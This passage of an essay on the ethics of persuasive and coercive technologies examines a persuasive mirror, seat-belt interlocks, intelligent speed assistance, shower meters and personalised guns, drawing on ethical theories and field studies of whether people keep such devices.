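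The purpose matters too. On some Dutch roads, the authorities have replaced the line down the middle with a line near each side, which makes the road look narrower and leads drivers to slow down. This influence is hidden and weak, like the smell in the shop, but Verbeek thinks many people would find it less objectionable, presumably because slower driving protects others while overspending benefits only the shop. By Smids's test, the markings may still be manipulative if drivers don't realise why they are slowing down. They would pass if the authorities announced what they were doing, and they would probably still work.

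### The mirror that shows a future self

In 2005 the consulting company Accenture introduced the idea of a Persuasive Mirror, according to a column in Cursor, the magazine of Eindhoven University of Technology. The mirror changes its user's reflection to show the effects of their lifestyle. Insurance-Canada.ca's *High-Tech Mirror from Accenture Offers Look into the Future* describes webcams and sensors around the house that record visits to the refrigerator, use of the treadmill and time on the couch. Software works out how this behaviour will affect the person's appearance. Someone who sits around all day can watch his face grow fat, and a smoker might see how ashen and weary he will look in twenty years.

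Suppose Tom is worried about his drinking. The table applies the tests to three versions of the mirror. In the first, he buys it himself and its forecasts are as accurate as possible. In the second, the forecasts are equally accurate, but the software secretly shows them when he is tired and easily upset, because they affect him more then. In the third, his health insurer receives the mirror's data and charges him more if he refuses to install it.

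| Test | Tom buys it | It secretly chooses upsetting moments | His insurer charges more if he refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thaler and Sunstein's opt-out | Passes, since he can cover the mirror | Passes, since he can still cover it | Doubtful if refusing is expensive |
| Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander's rules | Passes if the designers would accept it for themselves | May pass, if telling him would spoil a good purpose | Needs special scrutiny, because the insurer sees the data |
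| Smids's voluntariness | Passes | Fails as manipulation | Fails if the higher price amounts to a threat |
| Nickel and Spahn's communication | He shares the aim but can't answer back | Fails, since it works around his judgement | Fails if he doesn't share the aim |
| Verbeek's assessment | Depends on its side effects and built-in norms | The hidden method counts against it | Depends also on what it does to his relations with the insurer |

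The sharpest disagreement is about the secret timing. Every picture is accurate, so the mirror doesn't break the rule against false information. Tom might discount what he saw if he knew about the timing, so the exception to the rule about openness seems to apply. Smids's test gives the better answer, because Tom agreed to see the likely results of his drinking, but not to have someone work out when he would be least able to think about them. The designers could easily ask him whether he wanted this. If he said yes, he would know about the method and could turn it off, which would largely remove the objection.

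Even when Tom chooses the mirror and nobody deceives him, it doesn't fully meet Nickel and Spahn's standard. He can't explain to it that he drank last night because his sister got married. He can't explain himself to a bathroom scale either, but nobody thinks the scale wrongs him, because it only reports his weight. The mirror's designers built it to change what he does. They chose to show his face rather than, say, a chart of his liver function, presumably because people care about their looks. The mirror comes closer to being a source of information if Tom can see how the software makes its forecasts and correct it when it is wrong.

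The forecasts are also a problem, because nobody knows what Tom will look like in twenty years. An accurate mirror would have to show a range of faces, some of them not much worse than the one he will have if he stops drinking. This would be less persuasive than a single grey face, so the designers are always tempted to exaggerate. The webcams record everyone in the house, including Tom's daughter. She never agreed to have a machine count her visits to the refrigerator, so for her the mirror isn't voluntary even in the first version.

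The other tests miss Verbeek's point that the mirror contains a view about how people should live. It would have strongly discouraged the way of life of Jim Morrison or of the Dutch rock musician Herman Brood, and it isn't obvious that their lives had no value or that only a puritan life is worth living. Verbeek imagines someone who comes home from a splendid evening with friends and finds a grey, aged face in the bathroom mirror. The picture may be accurate, and the person may have paid for it, but it shows only the harm the evening did. The mirror doesn't show the harm to someone who went home early for twenty years and lost touch with his friends.

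This doesn't show that the mirror is wrong, since Tom may have already thought about his friends and decided that he still wants to drink less. But it does show that consent and accuracy aren't enough for a balanced influence, and that designers should say openly which goods their device takes into account. It also matters a great deal who wants the change. *Behavior change beyond intervention* reports that Fogg distinguished between persuasive intent from the designer, from the surroundings and from users themselves. The case for the mirror is strongest when the intent is Tom's own, which is also when Achterhuis's argument about weakness of will applies.

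### Does a device make people better?

A debate about skill has revived the old objection that steered behaviour isn't really moral. In 2025 the philosophers Gloria Andrada and Adam Carter published a paper on what smart technologies mean for theories of *know-how* (knowing how to swim, for example). *Intellectualists* think that knowing how to do something consists in knowing certain facts. Andrada and Carter concentrated on the *anti-intellectualist* view that it consists in being able to do the thing intentionally.

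A reply from the same year, *Smart Moral Technologies and Anti-Intellectualism about Abilities* (2025), applies the discussion to technologies meant to improve people morally. It praises Andrada and Carter for showing what is and isn't at stake, and for listing general questions we can ask about any ability and the technology connected with it. It also finds an implicit question in their paper about how far such abilities depend on people's social and cultural surroundings.

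Suppose Tom drinks moderately while he has the mirror and goes back to his old habits when it breaks. If know-how is knowledge of facts, he may have known how to drink moderately all along, since he always knew he should stop after two glasses. If it is an ability to do so intentionally, as anti-intellectualists hold, perhaps he never had it, or had it only together with the mirror. Anti-intellectualists have to decide whether an ability that depends on a device is really his.

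The alcohol lock is a clearer case. A man who stays off the road because his car won't start isn't intentionally refraining from driving drunk, so on the anti-intellectualist view the lock gives him no moral know-how. The mirror at least works through Tom's intentions, because he sees the face and decides to go home. This makes it more plausible that persuasive devices improve their users than that locks do, though persuasive devices aren't necessarily better at preventing deaths.

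An ability shouldn't be dismissed just because it depends on a device. Plenty of people drink moderately because their friends do, and would drink more in other company. We usually say that their self-control has limits, not that they have none. If being good required behaving well in any surroundings, few people might qualify. It would still be useful to know whether Tom could manage without the mirror, which could be tested by switching it off after a few months.

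## What happened when people were given devices that steer them

Governments, companies and researchers have given many people devices meant to improve their conduct, and in several cases later took them away. The results matter for Achterhuis's proposal because a device can't improve the behaviour of someone who has disconnected it. They are also evidence about whether artefacts change what people want or only what they do.

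### Cars that wouldn't start

The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), a report requested by the U.S. Congress, describes a real counterpart to Latour's story about trying to get around his own seat belt. American regulations had required belts in all new cars since 1968, but few drivers wore them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, wanted airbags or belts that fastened themselves, but in the meantime it accepted a flashing light and a buzzer that went on for at least a minute if the driver put the car in gear without fastening the belt. Drivers soon learned to buckle the belt behind the seat, or to tie a knot in it to keep it from retracting.

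From August 1973, NHTSA therefore required an interlock in new cars that had no automatic protection. The engine wouldn't start unless the people in front fastened their belts after sitting down, so they could no longer get around the system by leaving the belts permanently buckled.

NHTSA had done little testing. In the one study it had paid for, people in rental cars wore belts on 23% of trips with no reminder, about 50% with a buzzer and 56% with an interlock. The difference between the buzzer and the interlock wasn't statistically significant, and a third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system in their own car. Another study had found that the buzzer had no detectable effect in privately owned cars. People are less likely to tamper with a car they have to give back, so rental cars were a poor guide to what owners would do.

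On the road, the interlock did much better than the buzzer. Observers in six urban areas found that 59% of drivers of 1974 cars were wearing belts, compared with 28% in 1973 cars with buzzers and 23% in 1972 cars with no reminder. A second study, in 19 cities, found 67% belt use in 1974 cars. But many owners disconnected or bypassed the interlock, and belt use in these cars fell. A later survey reported by Automotive Fleet found that only 29.2% of people in 1974 cars wore belts, still slightly more than in 1975 and 1976 cars.

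In October 1974, about fourteen months after the rule took effect, Congress prohibited NHTSA from requiring an interlock or any buzzer that lasted longer than eight seconds. NHTSA then settled for a light and a chime lasting four to eight seconds. Drivers had little reason to disconnect the new system, because it had almost no effect. When researchers tested it on rental cars at Phoenix airport, 13.1% of drivers wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% in cars with no reminder.

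People may have objected to the interlock's ordinary faults as well as to its use of force. It stopped them from idling the engine or moving the car a few metres without a belt. The Transportation Research Board mentions later research suggesting that most drivers buckle up after starting the engine, so the interlock got in the way even of people who intended to wear a belt. A gearshift interlock also uses force, but it is less of a nuisance because it lets the driver start the engine first. According to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*, about 80% of participants in a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, found a gearshift interlock acceptable, while only 32% favoured one on the ignition.

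Timing probably mattered too. The Marist Poll cites NHTSA's view that people opposed the interlock partly because only 11% to 14% of Americans wore belts at the time. The interlock therefore made most drivers do something they didn't usually do and weren't convinced was worth doing. The participants in the IIHS study had grown up with belts.

Verbeek defended moralised devices by comparing them with laws, and the history of seat belts lets us compare the two. In a 1978 survey, Americans preferred automatic crash protection by two to one over being forced to wear belts, whether by technology or by law. But New York passed a belt law in 1984, most other states followed, and belt use rose from 14% that year to 62% in 1992. Like the interlock, the laws aimed to force people to wear belts, but they arrived one state at a time, after much lobbying and public argument, and drivers could still disobey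 and risk a fine. We can't tell which of these differences made the laws easier to accept, and attitudes to belts had also changed in the meantime.

### Cars that know the speed limit

*Intelligent speed assistance* uses a camera, a digital map or both to work out the speed limit. Some versions only warn a driver who exceeds it, and others also slow the car down. The European Union has required some form of the system in all new cars since July 2024. Drivers can override it or switch it off, but it turns back on the next time they start the car.

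The most informative trial took place in Britain, long before the European rule. Carsten, Fowkes and colleagues (*Executive Summary of Project Results*, 2008) lent specially equipped cars to 79 drivers for six months each. The system was off for the first month, on for the next four and off again for the last. While it was on, it prevented the car from accelerating beyond the speed limit and braked gently if necessary. Drivers could override it by pressing a red button on the steering wheel or pushing the accelerator to the floor.

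Drivers sped less on most kinds of road while the system was on, and very high speeds fell the most. When the researchers switched it off, speeding generally went back up, though the effect on the highest speeds on 70 mph roads showed signs of lasting. Yet the drivers' stated intention to speed was lowest at the end of the last month, when the system was off. They had come to see that speeding saved them little time, but they also believed more strongly than before that it would make them feel good. If the researchers had only asked drivers about their intentions, they might have concluded that the device had changed how they drove for good.

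The people who most needed the system used it least. Men, younger drivers and people who had said they intended to speed overrode it more than others did. Jamson (2006), in *Would those who need ISA, use it?*, found something similar in two studies with 18 drivers in total. The drivers could turn a speed limiter on or off, and they used it for about half of their driving time. In the study on real roads, those who admitted to enjoying speeding used it less.

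In the British trial, only 54% of the drivers were willing to have the system in their own car if using it was voluntary, but 62% approved of requiring it in all new cars, and 56% approved of making every driver use it. These answers may be consistent. The drivers felt less safe with the system in fast-moving traffic, and Jamson's drivers were inclined to keep up with the cars around them. Someone who doesn't want to be the only slow driver on a motorway may be happy to slow down if everyone has to. Ann and Bob had the same problem with their guns, since each preferred a situation that neither could bring about alone.

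### Why drivers switch them off

The volunteers in the British trial had a well-maintained system and a map that researchers had prepared for the area, while ordinary drivers have whatever came with the car. SWOV, the Dutch road-safety institute, says that studies of speed assistance have found average speeds 2 to 7 km/h lower, but this reduction depends on people using it.

There doesn't seem to be a reliable figure for how many European motorists switch off speed assistance. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, describes a survey of more than 500 German truck drivers in *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey*. In that survey, 16% disabled speed assistance and 56% disabled lane keeping, which steers the vehicle back when it drifts. British motorists, by contrast, turned off speed assistance more often than any other feature,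 with lane keeping second, according to CarExpert's *Australian drivers are turning off annoying safety systems, study shows*.

The largest recent survey, with 13,374 responses mostly from Germany and Austria, is in MdynamiX's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems* (2025), a report for the motoring federation FIA. It found that 30.7% of drivers switched off lane keeping, but only 12.8% did so with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car in front. FIA Region I, the federation's European branch, says that many of the drivers also considered speed assistance less reliable than cruise control and used it less.

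One explanation is that adaptive cruise control is optional, whereas European rules require lane keeping in new cars. Another is that cruise control works better. Drivers in the survey gave lane keeping poor marks for precision and liked it least on country roads, where MdynamiX thinks it could do the most good. The two explanations are hard to separate, because an optional system has to be good enough to sell. Drivers who felt very familiar with lane keeping gave it an average satisfaction score of 3.49 out of 5, compared with 1.80 among those who didn't. Better instruction might therefore help, although people who dislike a system may also never bother to get to know it.

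Drivers in other reports made the same complaints. Among the German truck drivers, 32% had received no briefing on their systems and 53% complained about frequent warnings, errors and interventions. In an Australian survey of more than 500 drivers, reported in Collision Repair Mag's *Safety Switch*, a fifth had turned off at least one safety feature. Nearly half of these drivers said the systems made them anxious or distracted, and 41% didn't trust the systems to work properly.

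A speed-assistance system can pass an official test and still annoy its users. According to Carwow's *Drivers are turning off safety systems because they don't trust them*, the British testing organisation Thatcham Research says that official assessments measure accuracy over the distance travelled, while its own tests focus on the places where the speed limit changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the limit changes 20 times on a 100-kilometre route, and that the car keeps showing the old limit for half a kilometre after ten of those changes. The display is wrong for only 5 kilometres, so it is 95% accurate by distance. But the driver has seen it fail at half the changes, often with a warning sound, and may reasonably conclude that it doesn't work.

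In June 2026 the Institute of Transport Administration's *Regulatory gap affecting intelligent speed assist performance* (2026) reported that road tests had revealed a gap in how Britain and Europe approve these systems. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, has begun checking the accuracy of speed-limit information on real roads, according to ETSC's *Euro NCAP* (2026). Euro NCAP's ratings are voluntary, but manufacturers care about them.

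None of these figures shows whether the European rule has reduced crashes. MdynamiX cites an Austrian study's forecast that speed assistance could reduce crashes by 8% in 2040, but this depends on drivers leaving the system on. When the first stage of the rule took effect in 2022, Steve Gooding of the RAC Foundation, a British motoring research body, predicted in Highways News' *Cars will "slow down if drivers are speeding" under EU safety tech* that many motorists would tire of switching it off. That may be how the rule works in practice, because drivers have to switch speed assistance off again on every trip, whereas they could disconnect the seat-belt interlock once.

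Americans, who have no such rule, seem fairly open to the idea. Reagan and Cicchino (2025), in *ISA in the USA?*, surveyed 1,802 drivers. According to the summary in IIHS's *Intelligent speed assistance protocol* (2026), more than 60% would accept a system that warned them about speeding, and about half would accept one that slowed the car. Most of them had presumably never driven with one. Drivers in the British trial, who did use one, found it less useful after a month than they had expected, then changed their minds again as they got used to it.

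### Shower meters

Achterhuis's example was a water-saving shower head. Verena Tiefenbeck and her colleagues tested a gentler device, a meter that shows people how much they are using while they shower. It fits between the hose and the shower head and displays the litres of water used, the energy needed to heat it, an efficiency grade from A to G, and a polar bear on an ice floe that shrinks as the shower goes on.

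Tiefenbeck, Goette and colleagues (2018), in *Overcoming Salience Bias*, gave the meters to 697 Swiss households. For the first ten showers, every meter displayed only the temperature, and the average shower used about 45 litres. After that, two randomly chosen groups also saw their consumption, while a third continued to see only the temperature. In the groups that saw their consumption, water and energy use fell by 22% straight away and stayed down for the two months of the study. One of these groups could also see how much the previous shower had used, but this made no difference.

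Households that had been using the most energy per shower also saved the most. For each extra kilowatt-hour a household had used per shower, the meter saved about a third of a kilowatt-hour more. This is the reverse of what happened with speed assistance. A likely reason is that fast drivers often enjoy driving fast, whereas many people who take long showers just lose track of time. Tiefenbeck and colleagues favour a similar explanation, but say they can't rule out others.

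These households had all volunteered. They had taken part in an earlier electricity study and were to get a free meter as thanks, whether or not they joined this one. To join, they had to fill in a survey and agree to share their shower data. They were younger, better educated and less concerned about the environment than the Swiss population. Even so, people who sign up for an energy study may be unusually willing to respond to a meter.

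To find out whether the meters would work on people who hadn't signed up, Tiefenbeck and others installed them in 265 rooms at six Swiss hotels. The guests didn't know about the experiment beforehand and didn't pay for the hot water. The meters displayed consumption in some rooms, chosen at random, and only the temperature in the others. Over 19,596 showers, guests who could see their consumption used 11.4% less energy.

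It would be a mistake to treat the difference between 22% and 11.4% as the effect of volunteering. The hotels had more efficient showers, and guests who saw only the temperature used 1.88 kilowatt-hours per shower, compared with 2.62 in the homes, so they had less to save. Most guests also stayed only a night or two, so the fairest comparison is with the volunteers' first few showers. The calculation goes like this:

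- In their first three showers with feedback, the volunteers saved about 0.46 kilowatt-hours each time.
- The hotel guests started 0.74 kilowatt-hours lower. If the meter saves 0.32 less for each kilowatt-hour of lower use, we should expect them to save about 0.24 less.
- That leaves an expected saving of 0.22. The guests actually saved 0.215.

*Leveraging digital technologies for fostering resource conservation among the general public*, one researcher's account of the work, therefore calls the savings of the guests and the volunteers comparable. The agreement is impressive, but it depends on assuming that differences between hotels and homes work the same way as differences among homes. The guests may also have thought the hotel was watching their consumption. The hotel experiment gives good evidence that the meter works on people who didn't choose it, but it doesn't measure how much volunteering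 adds, and the stays were too short to show whether the effect lasts.

Byrne, Goette and colleagues (2021), in *The Habit-Forming Effects of Feedback*, studied persistence by programming meters in Australian homes to switch their feedback on and off. The feedback reduced water use by about 15%. According to their estimates, six weeks of it still had some effect ten weeks after it stopped. They think that people had got into the habit of paying attention to their water use, and that this habit slowly faded. (Some of the researchers have ties to Amphiro, the company that makes the meters. Two of its co-founders helped to design or carry out the hotel study but didn't analyse the data.)

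Two further experiments help to explain why the meter works. Fang, Goette and colleagues (2023), in *Complementarities in Behavioral Interventions*, found that live feedback saved energy by itself, while written reports about the environmental effects of showering helped only when people also had the feedback. Knowing that long showers are wasteful seems to help only if something reminds you at the right moment. *Beyond the Margin* describes an experiment in which a shower timer had no detectable effect, while a water-saving shower head like Achterhuis's reduced households' total water use by about 5%. Adding live feedback to the shower head doubled the saving to about 10%.

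### Guns that recognise their owner

A personalised gun fires only for an authorised user, which could prevent some shootings by children and thieves. It has faced strong opposition, partly because of a law meant to promote it. A 2002 New Jersey law required shops in the state to stop selling any other kind of handgun three years after a personalised one went on sale anywhere in the United States. In 2014 a Maryland gun dealer planned to sell the Armatix iP1, a pistol that worked only close to a special wristwatch, but gave up after receiving death threats. Many gun owners feared that a single sale would trigger the New Jersey rule. In 2019 the state replaced the rule with a requirement that dealers stock at least one approved model.

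The NRA says it objects to making the technology compulsory, not to the technology itself. The New Jersey law made it hard to oppose one without opposing the other, because every voluntary buyer would have helped to take away other people's choice. Even someone who wanted a personalised gun for their own home could have had a reason to oppose the sale of such guns.

Reliability is also a more serious problem than it is for speed assistance. The gun can fail by not firing for its owner or by firing for the wrong person, as the Armatix did in 2017 when a hacker showed that cheap magnets would unlock it. A wrong speed limit is usually just irritating, but someone who buys a gun for self-defence may need it only once, and it has to work then. Making the lock less strict makes the gun more likely to fire for its owner, but usually also for other people. Newer designs, such as a pistol from the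 American company Biofire that recognises its owner's fingerprint or face, are meant to work without a watch. Even if they sell well, the first buyers will be people who wanted such a gun, and the shower experiments show that results from volunteers may not apply to everyone else.

### What makes people keep a device

The cases differ in several ways at once:

| Device | Who chooses it | Can users see the influence? | Who benefits most | How users can escape it |
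|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat-belt interlock | The regulator | Yes | The person wearing the belt | Disconnect it once |
| Speed assistance in the EU | Lawmakers | Yes, though they may not know why it is wrong | Drivers and everyone else on the road | Override it, or switch it off on each trip |
| Shower meter at home | The household | Yes | The household and the environment | Remove it or ignore it |
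| Shower meter in a hotel | The hotel | They see the display but don't know about the experiment | The hotel and the environment | Ignore it |
| Personalised gun | The buyer, unless a law requires it | Yes | Children, possible victims of theft and the owner | Buy an ordinary gun, or defeat the lock |

With so few cases and so many differences between them, we can't work out how much each factor matters. Choice is less decisive than one might expect, since the hotel guests responded to a meter they hadn't chosen. Benefit to the user doesn't seem to be enough to make people accept a device either. A third of the rental-car drivers would have disconnected a belt system that plainly protected them, and the interlock benefited its users more directly than any other device in the table.

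There is better evidence that errors and nuisance lead drivers to switch systems off. Drivers give these as their reasons, and they keep using adaptive cruise control, which they find reliable. The Car Expert similarly observes that drivers are more likely to leave a system on if it is accurate and easy to live with. A designer who makes an ignored warning louder may therefore get fewer drivers to slow down, if more of them turn it off.

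The cases also suggest that feedback works best when inattention leads people to do something they don't much want to do, such as take a long shower. Feedback is less promising for drivers who know the speed limit and like exceeding it, and a voluntary device may do very little to slow them. This is a reason for stronger measures where other people are in danger, though drivers can defeat those too.

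Morrow's and Verbeek's accounts suggested removing a device as a rough test of whether it has changed what people want. Most drivers in the British trial went back to speeding after the device was removed, so it had probably changed what they could easily do more than what they wanted. Belt use in 1974 cars also fell a long way once owners had disconnected the interlock. The shower meter did have a lasting effect, but it seems to have been a habit of noticing rather than a new concern for the environment. These results don't count against Verbeek's claims about ultrasound, which concern a single decision rather than a daily routine. They do suggest that designers shouldn't expect a few months of better behaviour with a device to make people more virtuous.

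### Why use doesn't show that a device is legitimate

Widespread use of a device doesn't necessarily mean that its users approve of it. Autobody News' *More Drivers Embracing ADAS Features Like Lane Departure Prevention, Speed Alerts* reports that front crash prevention was on in 94% of the American vehicles in one study, and treats this as a sign of acceptance. But it also mentions that drivers often can't disable these systems. Drivers in commercial fleets may have no say either. IIHS studied 13 fleets whose vehicles actively limit their speed, and most of the fleets found that the technology could reduce speeding. The employers had decided to install it, partly to save money, so the drivers' use of it doesn't show that they approved, though they may well have.

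Even when people are free to stop using a device, they may continue for bad reasons. They may not have noticed its influence, or may find it too much trouble to escape. Very few people will switch off a device that manipulates them well, and the companies in the social media trial in Los Angeles had no difficulty getting people to use their products. So a high rate of use is compatible with failing Smids's test of voluntariness, and can even result from failing it.

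Rejection is just as hard to interpret. Americans got rid of the interlock, but seat belts reduce the risk of death for people in the front of a car by about 45%, so many people who disconnected the device would probably have been better off with it. Their complaints showed that it was unpopular and badly designed, but not whether the government was entitled to impose it. That depends on how far the state may protect adults from themselves. Speed limiters are easier to justify in this respect, even if many drivers switch them off, because speeding endangers other people.

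The hotel meters worked, but they still raise a question about consent. The guests could see the display and were free to ignore it, so it was hardly manipulative, but they didn't know they were in an experiment, and the hotel kept the money they saved. A notice in the bathroom explaining the meter would have dealt with much of this. It probably wouldn't have spoiled the effect, since the volunteers at home knew what the meter was for and saved at least as much.
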